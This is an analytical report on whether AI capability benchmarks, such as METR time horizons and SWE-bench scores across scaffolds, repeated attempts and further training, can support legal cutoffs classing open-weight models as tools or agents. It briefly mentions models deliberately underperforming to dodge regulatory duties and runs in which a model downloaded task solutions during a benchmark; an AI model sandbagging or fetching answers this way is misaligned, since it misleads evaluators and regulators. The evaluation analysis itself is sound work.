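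The people METR times have little background in the task, like a new employee or a contractor, and METR thinks their times probably overestimate how long an expert would take in everyday work. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Including failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, which would put Kimi K2 Thinking's at 74 to 85 minutes instead of 58. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3, and Kimi's could be as little as 25 minutes or as much as 133.

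An error of this kind shifts every model's measured horizon in the same direction, so it changes the order very little. It matters for a legal cutoff in hours, because the cutoff stays fixed while the horizons shift. The trend is much more robust, and ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A model's time horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimated GPT-5's horizon at 14.5 hours on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, compared with about 3.6 hours on Time Horizon 1.1. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 37.7 and about 12 hours. Under a legal cutoff of eight hours, GPT-5 would be above the limit on the first suite and below it on the second. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) also found that horizons in other domains grew at similar exponential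 rates but differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons over all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

Most real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that nearly all of the tasks are scored automatically, involve no one else and rarely punish mistakes, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR has acknowledged the limits of the tasks and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI to argue that the research tasks AI can handle are much shorter than METR's chart suggests.

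These objections are strong against using a horizon to predict job losses, but weaker against using it to classify models. A model that does an hour of clean software work unaided is agent-capable in software, even if it would fail at an hour of negotiation. False negatives are more likely than false positives, since a model may be an effective agent in sales or fraud but do poorly at programming and cybersecurity. A suite of office tasks with human completion times would identify some of these models, but it would be expensive.

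Developers could also influence the result. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. It warned that developers might train on similar problems to look more advanced. A developer trying to avoid duties that apply to agent-capable models would instead have an incentive to make its model look less advanced, and METR has said that its evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 was not robust to a model that deliberately underperforms.

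### The ceiling at 16 hours

METR's method estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, which is hard to locate when the model solves nearly every task. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described Time Horizon 1.1 as nearly saturated, and the tracker has carried a warning since May that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimate of about 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

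The ceiling hardly matters for a low cutoff. Even the bottom of that interval is above four hours, so a regulator using a four-hour cutoff can classify Opus 4.6 without a more precise estimate of its horizon. The same is true of a very capable open-weight model. The ceiling would matter if the law set the cutoff at a week of work or defined it relative to the strongest model.

In November 2026 METR replaced much of what it had been using to measure time horizons. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) gives equal weight to the difficulty of measurement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for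 METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Adding longer tasks should make the ceiling less of a problem, and adding open-ended ones should make the measure less dependent on software tasks with automatic checks. But each extension also changes the measurement, as the move from 170 to 228 tasks did for GPT-5, so a law would have to name the version of the task set, as it would for BFCL.

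### How far behind the open models are

The table suggests that leading open-weight models were six to nine months behind the closed frontier between late 2024 and late 2025. The apparent increase from six months to nine is too small to trust. If a horizon estimate may be off by a factor of two and horizons double every four months, each lag may be off by about four months.

Other comparisons also put the lag between open and closed models at several months, with wide variation. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek-R1 appeared only four months after o1-preview, the first reasoning model. On the broad capability index in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Kimi K2 (July 2025) scores 140.4 and OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) scores 142.3. The difference is within the margin of error, but it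 is consistent with a lag of more than seven months.

Developers' own figures suggest a smaller gap. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). These results may understate the gap, because Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish and the open models may have been tuned more to public tests.

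The uncertainty matters when a regulator has no direct measurement. Kimi K3's horizon would be near GPT-5's, about three and a half hours, if it was nine months behind, and near Opus 4.6's 12 hours if it was four months behind. An eight-hour cutoff would fall between these guesses, so the regulator would have to measure the horizon directly.

### Fixed and moving lines

If the frontier horizon doubles every four months, it rises eightfold in a year. METR estimates the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a return to about one doubling every seven months by 2027, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The index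 doesn't measure time horizons, but the faster growth is evidence against a slowdown at Anthropic and makes a long pause in the trend less likely.

At this rate, a fixed cutoff would soon be outdated. If a regulator set it at one hour, Kimi K2 Thinking would have been almost exactly at the cutoff in November 2025. If open models keep up a four-month doubling, the best of them would reach eight hours by November 2026, and open models a year behind would reach the one-hour cutoff. By November 2027, models two years behind would reach it too. Small models meant for phones might stay below it for longer, but the cutoff would eventually flag nearly every new general-purpose release.

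A model that can do an hour of human work will be no less agent-capable in 2028, even if others can do a month of work by then, so its classification would still hold. In that case, the cutoff would no longer help sort new releases, because treating all of them as agents would give almost the same result without a test. It would still be useful for the thousands of models already published. Their weights don't change, though better scaffolds and further training can lengthen their horizons.

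A cutoff that rises with the longest measured horizon would keep separating new releases into agents and tools, but it could also reclassify older models. Suppose the regulator sets the cutoff at one quarter of the longest measured horizon, and the strongest closed model has a horizon of 16 hours. The cutoff is then four hours, and an open-weight model with a five-hour horizon counts as an agent. Four months later, the longest horizon reaches 32 hours and the cutoff rises to eight. The five-hour model now counts as a tool, although it can do everything it could before and anyone who had a copy still has it.

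The one-quarter cutoff also determines which open-weight models the rule can identify as agent-capable. If horizons double every four months, a model eight months behind the frontier has a quarter of the frontier horizon, so the best open-weight model would be exactly at the cutoff. If open developers fell a year behind, their best model would have one eighth of the frontier horizon, and the rule would class every open-weight model as a tool, however long the tasks it could do.

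The argument for a cutoff that moves with the frontier is that a model well behind it adds little to what people can already do with stronger ones. This is more convincing for closed models than for open ones, because the operator of a closed model can refuse a request or suspend an account. An open-weight model with a five-hour horizon can give someone an ability they could not get from any stronger system. Better defences would be a stronger reason to relax old classifications, and defences may improve as the frontier advances, but the length of the longest horizon is poor evidence that they have.

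A schedule of revisions is a compromise between the two. Even with the six-monthly updates in one EU proposal, the frontier task horizon would grow about 2.8-fold between revisions. Regulators could also keep each model's original classification when they raise the cutoff, so that no existing agent is reclassified as a tool. But two models with the same abilities would then carry different duties because one came out a few months earlier.

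A cutoff set relative to the frontier also depends on the least reliable part of METR's scale. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, so a cutoff at one quarter of that model's time horizon could fall anywhere from 75 minutes to more than 16 hours.

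## Experiments that change only the scaffold

Every agent score, whether a percentage or a task horizon, reflects the scaffold as well as the model. Researchers can measure the scaffold's contribution by changing it while keeping the model and tasks the same. If the scores hardly change, a regulator can test each open-weight model once with any reasonable scaffold. If they change by ten points or more, two laboratories using different scaffolds may disagree about whether the same model is a tool or an agent.

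### Large gaps in published scores

The position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks. Its main example is Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, which solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks with SEAL, a standardised scaffold, and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Opus 4.5 would therefore pass a 50% cutoff with Claude Code but not with SEAL. The six leading models ranged only from 41.0% to 45.9% under SEAL. The paper also reports that changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking.

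The paper takes the Opus scores from a leaderboard page that the company Morph published in March 2026, and the 11- and 15-point ranges from *Why benchmarking is hard*, a December 2025 post for Epoch AI by Florian Brand and a co-author. It also concedes that different teams, with different budgets, built the scaffolds on public leaderboards. These scaffolds differ in many ways, so a gap between two of their scores cannot be traced to any one difference.

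Some of the gap for Opus 4.5 may come from finding answers rather than from skill, because early versions of Pro's environment contained the published fixes. When Dan and colleagues left the network open on their repaired version, 32 of 642 runs of Claude Opus 5 contacted sites that host code, and 25 downloaded the project the task came from. A scaffold with good search and web tools makes such answers easier to find. Dan and colleagues switched off Claude Code's web tools in their sealed tests, but nothing in the position paper indicates whether the 55.4% run had similar protection.

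The paper's own experiment is better controlled. It compared three scaffolds by running GPT-5.4 and two open-weight models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each, with the same 50-step limit. The minimal scaffold did not shorten the history, retry failed calls or check the model's work. The improved one shortened the history and the tool descriptions and retried failed calls. The full one also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

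| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

In this table, switching scaffolds changed GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two models' scores by 8.5, while switching models under a fixed scaffold changed the score by at most 5. If a regulator set a cutoff at 60%, all three models would be classed as tools with the first two scaffolds and as agents with the third.

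The experiment probably overstates how much scaffolds matter relative to models. The researchers chose these three models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, which made the differences between them small from the start. They also counted six rank reversals in nine comparisons, but three of those depend on a lead of half a point, which is one solved attempt in 200.

### Three scaffolds on 642 tasks

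Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2 with three scaffolds. The first, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and set no time limit on commands. Each model ran at its highest reasoning setting, under the benchmark's usual time limit and with no limit on the number of steps.

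| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

The scaffold made little difference to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling solved 66 tasks with OpenCode that it failed with Pi, and only 18 with Pi that it failed with OpenCode. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand trials.

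A 90% cutoff would class Inkling as an agent with OpenCode and as a tool with mini-swe-agent or Pi. With mini-swe-agent, Inkling solved 577 tasks, one short of the 578 it needed, and the gap between that score and its OpenCode score is small enough to be due to chance. With Pi, it fell 38 tasks short. If a regulator repeated all three tests, Inkling would probably miss the cutoff with Pi again, but the regulator could not predict the result with mini-swe-agent.

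Dan and colleagues also divided up the variation in whether a run solved its task. The task accounted for 32% of it, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Another 0.4% came from some scaffolds suiting some models better than others, and the remaining 65% was unexplained variation between runs. Together, the two scaffold shares are about a quarter of the model's, whereas in the position paper's experiment the scaffold's variance was nearly eight times the model's.

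The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million with every scaffold. If a law limited a tester's tokens or money per task, a model might run out before finishing when its scaffold uses twice as many tokens. The differences in the table are small under generous limits, but they might grow under tight ones.

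### Ranking models and ranking pairs

These experiments treat the scaffold as a disturbance to a model's score, but the score could instead be assigned to the model-scaffold pair, the complete system that did the work. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analyses how reliably benchmarks rank models and how reliably they rank model-scaffold pairs. It uses 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks, nine of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that tests agents independently of their developers. The per-benchmark results come only from those nine, which cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds.

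They used generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing that splits the variation in scores into parts with different causes. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in measured standings that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. It runs from 0, where the ranking is all noise, to 1. For models, it can be written as:

`R = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s))`

*M* is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. *MT* is the variance due to some models suiting particular tasks, and *MS* is the variance due to some models suiting particular scaffolds. *E* is the remaining variance, such as luck in a single run. The number of tasks is *t*, and the number of scaffolds is *s*. Terms divided by *t* shrink as the tester averages over more tasks, and terms divided by *s* shrink as the tester averages over more scaffolds.

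For pairs, the formula changes:

`R = (M + S + MS) / (M + S + MS + (MT + ST + E)/t)`

*S* is the variance between scaffolds, and *ST* is the variance that arises because some scaffolds suit particular tasks. *MS* now counts as signal rather than noise, because a scaffold that suits its model makes the pair better. All the remaining noise shrinks as the tester adds tasks.

Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for model-scaffold pairs on the nine benchmarks, and 0.15 to 0.84 for models. On HAL's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, the reliability was 0.99 for pairs and 0.54 for models. An unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability for models only to 0.55 on that benchmark, and by no more than 0.10 on any of the nine.

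Suppose a model solves 60% of all possible tasks with one scaffold and 40% with another, and a tester uses only the first. The score will usually fall between 50% and 70% with 100 tasks, and between 59% and 61% with 10,000. The extra tasks make the estimate for the first scaffold much more precise, but the tester cannot tell from them that the model would fall below a 50% cutoff with the second.

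The formula gives the same answer. Let *M*, *MT* and *MS* all equal 1, and let *E* equal 3.3, the value that Hardy and colleagues' statistical model fixes for it:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.66 |
| unlimited | 2 | unlimited | 0.67 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.78 |

Ten times as many tasks add 0.02. Spreading the original 100 runs over five scaffolds adds 0.14 at no extra cost in runs.

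As with the CAREFUL-Bench scores, a stable ranking is not enough for a cutoff, because a new scaffold can raise every model's score without changing the order. Hardy and colleagues therefore also give a formula for *absolute reliability*, which counts such common shifts as noise. It adds the general effect of the scaffold, *S/s*, and terms for the difficulty of the chosen tasks to the denominator. If *S* is also 1 in the example above, two scaffolds and unlimited tasks give 0.50 instead of 0.67. On several HAL benchmarks, absolute reliability stayed near zero however many tasks they assumed. They concluded that these benchmarks could not give reliable absolute scores for models, which a legal cutoff requires.

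That conclusion is about how well scores predict performance on other tasks and with other scaffolds. If a law named the exact tasks and scaffold, testers could reproduce a score closely, but they would be certifying only one model-scaffold pair on one test.

The estimates are uncertain because each HAL benchmark has only two or three scaffolds, and the SWE-bench data contain 26 model-scaffold pairs from 24 models, so only two models ran with both scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also measured how closely two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models. They estimated agreement at 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58. For CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of published papers, the estimate was 0.85, with a range from 0.63 to 0.95. Agreement between scaffolds clearly varies by benchmark, but two scaffolds are too few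 to say precisely by how much.

Reliability also depends on which models are in the pool. Hardy and colleagues note that it is lower for a group of similar frontier models, because *M* is small. Open-weight models on a download site range from FunctionGemma to Kimi K3, so they differ far more. If *M* were 10 in the example instead of 1, reliability with 50 tasks and two scaffolds would be 0.95. The regulator would rarely confuse the weakest models with the strongest, but models close to the cutoff would be as hard to order as before.

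### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from saturation. On Pro V2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 fail so few tasks that no scaffold could add more than a few points. A fairer comparison uses the *odds* of success, the number of tasks solved for each task failed. Claude Opus 4.5's odds were 0.85 with SEAL and 1.24 with Claude Code, a ratio of about 1.5. On Pro V2, the ratio between the best and worst scaffolds was 1.3 for GLM-5.3, 1.8 for Kimi K3 and 2.1 for Inkling. Chance could explain GLM-5.3's ratio and perhaps Kimi K3's, which rests on 11 tasks. But the three ratios are about as large as the one for Opus, so the small differences in points are weak evidence that scaffolds have stopped mattering.

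A scaffold's effect depends on a model's starting score, which affects where a cutoff does least harm. A scaffold that doubles the odds of success raises a model's score from 50% to 67%, but from 95% to only 97%. On a benchmark of moderate difficulty, the scaffold will therefore change scores most for models near a 50% cutoff, which are also the models for which a regulator most needs the test.

The comparison between scaffolds and models also depends on which models are tested. The position paper's three models were chosen to be nearly equal, while Pro V2's were up to 12 points apart. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with mini-swe-agent on 53 tasks taken from software that runs AI models for users. At their best settings, the models solved between 35% and 75% of the tasks. This 40-point range is larger than almost any scaffold effect in these studies.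 The claim that scaffolds matter more than models is therefore plausible for a few closely matched models, but very unlikely to hold for open-weight models in general.

Training is another possible explanation. If developers now train models to work from a command line in many different scaffolds, the choice of scaffold should matter less for newer models. Moonshot's models fit this pattern. Kimi K2 Thinking's score varied by up to 15 points across scaffolds, K2.6's by 8.5 and K3's by 1.7. But the tasks and scaffolds also changed, and K3 scored much closer to the ceiling. Inkling does not fit, since it lost 5.8 points when it moved from the bare command line to Pi's extra tools. None of the studies compared models with and without such training, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, scaffolds will matter most for older models and models without agent training, which are the ones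 that feature-based sorting would classify as tools.

The studies also compared different kinds of scaffold. Pi, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent are all coding agents in real use, while the position paper's minimal scaffold left out features on purpose. HAL usually pairs a general-purpose scaffold with one built for the benchmark. The position paper reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of HAL's SWE-bench tasks with the specialised scaffold and 34% with the general one. So good coding scaffolds appear to differ modestly on coding tasks, while an unsuitable scaffold can halve a score. Each controlled experiment used at most three scaffolds, so nobody knows how much scores would vary across a wider range of good ones.

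### Which scaffold a rule would name

A company that sells a coding agent ships a model and a scaffold together, so a regulator can test the pair, and such tests are highly reliable. An open-weight model is released without a scaffold. Each user chooses one, so a score for one pair is only a sample of what the model can do. A rule that classifies open-weight models has to judge the model from scores for pairs, and it can do that in at least three ways.

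The simplest option is to name one scaffold. Tests would be cheap and easy to repeat, and every developer would face the same conditions. But if a regulator had named Pi and set the cutoff at 90%, Inkling would have scored well below it and been classed as a tool, even though anyone could have switched to OpenCode and solved 48 more tasks. A developer who wanted a low score could also train its model to perform badly with the named scaffold and well with others. The scaffold would also have to run in every test environment, and Dan and colleagues had to repair some of theirs before Pi and OpenCode would install.

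Averaging several scaffolds makes the result depend less on any one of them, as the formula predicts. Inkling's average over the three is 88.5%, still below the cutoff. An average is useful for comparing models, but it is poorly suited to Aguirre's question of what a system can easily be made to do, because users keep whichever scaffold works.

Taking the highest score among several scaffolds addresses Aguirre's question more directly, but it is biased upward. Suppose a model's true success rate is 89% with each of three scaffolds. On 642 tasks, a single test would give a score of 90% or higher about 22% of the time. If the three results were independent, at least one would reach 90% about 53% of the time. Because the scaffolds share the same tasks, the real figure would be lower than 53% but still above 22%. The tester can correct for this by rerunning the winning scaffold on new tasks and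 using only the second result.

Trying several scaffolds is affordable for prominent models. Dan and colleagues spent about three dollars per task on the closed models whose costs they report. At that price, a full run of Pro V2 costs about $1,900, and testing three scaffolds costs under $6,000. Doing this for every model on a download site would be expensive, so a regulator might use one scaffold to dismiss models that score far below the cutoff and run the full comparison only on the rest. The margin for dismissing a model would have to allow for the largest effect that a better scaffold is likely to have. If a better scaffold can double the odds of solving a task, a model that scores 34% could reach 50%, so a regulator with a 50% cutoff would need to retest every model that scores about a third or higher.

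A model's highest score may later be exceeded, because anyone can write a new scaffold after the test and use it with weights that people have already downloaded. A classification as a tool would therefore have to include the test date and the versions of the scaffolds tried. Testers would not need to repeat a classification as an agent, since a later scaffold cannot remove a capability that an earlier one has already brought out.

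## Experiments that change the elicitation effort

Users can raise a model's score by choosing a better scaffold, running the model many times and keeping the attempt that works, or training it further. A test result shows what the model did with one tester's effort, so it is a lower bound on the model's ability unless contamination or faulty grading has inflated it.

METR (2024) warned evaluators that they can easily get a misleading result if they make no deliberate effort at elicitation, and that even after some effort they may not know whether other circumstances would bring out much stronger abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes elicitation as finding the score that a motivated bad actor could probably reach through prompting, more computation or *fine-tuning* (further training on chosen examples).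 It cites researchers who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times with tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques.

The gap between score and ability matters most for open-weight models, which other people can go on improving for years after the regulator's test.

### Up to 128 attempts per task

Oh and colleagues measured how much repeated attempts add. They tested 14 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families. The models have 3 to 35 billion parameters. Each model made 128 attempts at every task, covering the 200 base conversations of BFCL's multi-turn tasks, 500 tasks from WebShop (where the model searches a simulated shop for a product that matches a description) and 770 function-calling tasks from ACEBench.

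If a model succeeds in *c* of *n* recorded attempts at a task, the researchers estimate its pass@K as

`pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)`

where `C(a, b)` is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that K attempts, drawn at random from the recorded ones, are all failures. A model that succeeds 4 times in 128 has a pass@32 of about 69% on that task. The benchmark's pass@K is the average over all tasks. When K equals *n*, the estimate is simply 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did. The 49.1% that eight base models averaged on BFCL came from runs of exactly 32 attempts, so it is a direct count of tasks solved at least once.

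Those models averaged 15.6% on a single attempt. If every model had a 15.6% chance on every task, independent attempts would give a pass@32 of 1 − 0.844³², or over 99%. The observed mean pass@32 is lower partly because the models are unequal, with single-attempt scores from 0.8% to 33.8%. If each model had its own average chance on every task, the mean pass@32 would be about 83%. The remaining 34-point gap exists because tasks differ in difficulty for the same model. For example, a model that solves half the tasks 31% of the time and never solves the rest also averages about 15.6%, but its pass@32 is only 50%.

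In the runs with 128 attempts, the same eight base models solved an average of 58.0% of the BFCL tasks at least once, nine points more than with a quarter as many attempts.

The post-trained versions started much higher. The base models in this table used the light scaffold, and the post-trained ones used the benchmark's own.

| Model | Base, 1 attempt | Base, 32 attempts | Post-trained, 1 attempt | Post-trained, 32 attempts |
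|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.8% | 86.5% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 33.8% | 80.5% | 69.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.1% | 59.6% | 35.5% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 14.9% | 52.0% | 58.9% | 83.5% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 13.2% | 47.0% | 33.6% | 61.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8.3% | 40.0% | 31.7% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.2% | 21.0% | 23.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.8% | 6.3% | 11.5% | 27.5% |

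With a 50% cutoff and one attempt, no base models and three post-trained models count as agent-capable. With 32 attempts, four base models and six post-trained models do. A rule would have to state the number of attempts along with the cutoff, since the same percentage is much easier to reach with 32 attempts than with one.

### When base models overtake

With 128 attempts, the base model solved more tasks than its post-trained version in 26 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. Base models led in 11 of 14 pairs on WebShop and 12 of 14 on ACEBench, though seven of the ACEBench leads were under five points. On BFCL they led in only three pairs, one of them by a single task. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the largest base model in each family overtook its post-trained version after about 22 attempts, while the smallest never did.

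Oh and colleagues explain the overtaking by how post-training changes success on individual tasks. The base version of Gemma 4 31B solved 87.6% of the WebShop tasks in some attempts but not others, never solved the other 12.4%, and solved no task every time. After post-training, the model solved 26.0% of tasks every time and 30.0% in some attempts, and never solved 44.0%. Post-training made the model far more reliable on some tasks but stopped it from solving others that the base model occasionally solved.

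The *Sharpening Tax* measures how much less a model gains from retries after post-training. For each model, the calculation adds up the gaps between pass@K and the pass rate at every smaller number of attempts, then divides by (K − 1) times the single-attempt failure rate. The tax is the base model's result minus the post-trained model's. It was positive at 128 attempts in 36 of the 42 combinations, but a positive tax does not mean that the base model solves more tasks. On BFCL, Gemma 4 E4B has a positive tax even though its base version solved 27.0% of tasks and its post-trained version solved 38.5%.

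The researchers turned off *thinking mode*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, because their budget counted attempts and thinking uses more computation per attempt. Two post-trained models tested on BFCL did better with thinking on, but the base versions still caught up at large K. A regulator testing what users can do would leave thinking mode on.

A high pass@K is also useful only to someone who can tell which attempts succeeded. BFCL's grader has an answer key, which a user with a real task usually lacks. A programmer can run tests on 32 versions of a repair and discard the failures, but someone who asks for legal advice 32 times may not be able to tell which answer is right. The attempts must start from the same state, which a user can't restore after an agent has sent an email or transferred money.

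### Repeated runs on METR's tasks

The forum user who plotted METR's results by task had earlier argued that repeated runs close much of the gap between open and closed models. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, a model succeeds at least once in *n* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The user took *p* from METR's fitted curves for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking and concluded that two runs of these models would match most of their closed rivals, usually at a lower price. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking against Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% success.

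Kimi K2 Thinking has a 50% horizon of 58 minutes. By the same formula and METR's curve for the model, two attempts would extend this to about 2 hours 40 minutes, and four attempts to about 6 hours 25 minutes, which is longer than the 289 minutes that Opus 4.5 reaches in one attempt. Thirty-two attempts would give a horizon of 74 hours. Nobody has seen Kimi K2 Thinking do anything close to that, so the assumption must be wrong.

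This is the same mistake that turned 49% into 99% on BFCL. The fitted curve gives the average success rate for tasks of a certain length, but the formula treats that average as the chance of success on each task. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on half of the rest and failed every time on the other half. If its chance on the mixed tasks is about half, a second attempt raises its overall success rate from 50% to 58%, while the formula predicts 75%. More attempts would raise it to about 67%, or higher if GPT-5 has a small chance of solving some of the tasks it always failed.

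After a commenter raised this objection, the forum user checked the results for individual tasks and withdrew the general claim. Repeated runs probably do help Kimi K2 Thinking on tasks it sometimes solves, though they won't let it match Opus 4.5. This smaller effect may be enough to change which models pass a cutoff, since a model with a 58-minute horizon needs very little help to pass one hour.

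### Further training

Researchers usually train a model to act as an agent by having it imitate a stronger one. *SWE-Next* (2026), a typical example, ran 102,582 candidate tasks drawn from 3,971 Python projects and kept 2,308. Two closed models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, then worked on a sample of these tasks, and the researchers trained a student model on about 3,700 selected *trajectories* (complete records of an agent's run). None of the projects appear in SWE-bench, which reduces the risk that a better score there comes from contamination.

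Anyone can reuse public trajectories. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 of them, recorded with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) reports that a 72-billion-parameter model scored 48.6% on SWE-bench Verified after training on this set, and lists a 32-billion-parameter model from the SWE-smith project at 40.2%. Given ten attempts, Kimi-Dev's model solved 74.0% of the tasks at least once. That is a large gain, but if every task had a 48.6% chance of being solved on each attempt, the model would have solved nearly all of them.

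The next table compares scores before and after further training. Only the first row combines results from different test set-ups.

| Model before training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Verified | 4.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL multi-turn | 15.75% | 56.25% |
| FunctionGemma | Phone commands | 58% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 20.7% | 46.5% |
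| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FrozenLake, a grid-crossing puzzle | 26.3% | 63.7% |

The 61.4% is from *SWE-Master* (2026), an open framework that trains the model on long agent runs and then by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model practises on tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. Badertdinov and colleagues measured the 4.9% with a scaffold that the model handled badly, so some of the 56-point difference is due to the test, but probably not most of it. SWE-Master describes its starting model as having limited ability at such work, and SWE-Reasoner, an earlier further-trained version of the same model, had scored 46%.

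Oh and colleagues produced the two puzzle results with 200 steps of reinforcement learning, about 25,600 practice runs, and tested the model on puzzles it had not seen. Each episode allows at most five turns, so these gains are weak evidence about long tasks. A sampling method that makes the model's choices more varied on puzzles it keeps failing raised the Sokoban score to 61.1% with the same number of training steps. Training lowered pass@128 on both puzzles, as the results for the larger models would suggest.

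Better training methods keep improving what people can get from old weights. SWE-Gym's recipe keeps only the teacher runs whose repairs pass the tests. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) instead helps the teacher through hard issues that it would otherwise fail. This help added 8.0 points to the scores of the students, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, which was first published in 2024. Using the extra computation for four times as many unaided teacher runs did not produce the same gain. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports that its 4-billion-parameter model scored 11.3 points higher than SWE-Master's imitation-trained model of the same size, and 5.5 points higher than the SWE-Master model that also had reinforcement learning.

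The cost seems modest. Dan and colleagues paid about three dollars per task to run closed models, and at that rate recording 5,016 runs would cost about $15,000, plus the cost of discarded runs and the training itself. The teacher can also be an open-weight model. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) used about 430,000 trajectories, most of them generated by the open-weight GLM-5.2, that cover programming, search, office-type work and conversations. A ban on training with closed models' output would not stop this kind of training.

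### A model released just below the line

Suppose a regulator sets a cutoff at 50% on SWE-bench Verified and a new open-weight model scores 45%. An improvement as large as the one from SWE-Master's reinforcement-learning model to SWE-TRACE's model of the same size would take it past the cutoff. So would test-time scaling, which uses more computation on each task. With feedback from a language model at a setting of 8, test-time scaling raised SWE-Master's score from 61.4% to 70.8% without further training. A score five points below the cutoff therefore offers almost no assurance that the model will remain a tool rather than become an agent.

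Larger margins don't solve the problem either. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B would have missed a 50% cutoff by 45 points in its original form, yet an agent built from its weights passes comfortably. A cutoff low enough to catch such models would also flag nearly every capable chat model, so it would no longer distinguish the agent-capable ones.

The training gains depend on the test. The SWE-smith model that reached 40.2% on Verified appears to be the one that solved only 6.8% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks under a tight cost limit. Pro's tasks are harder and require larger changes. Even after training, the model scored far below a 50% cutoff on them, and a regulator using Pro would have been right to classify it as below the cutoff at the time.

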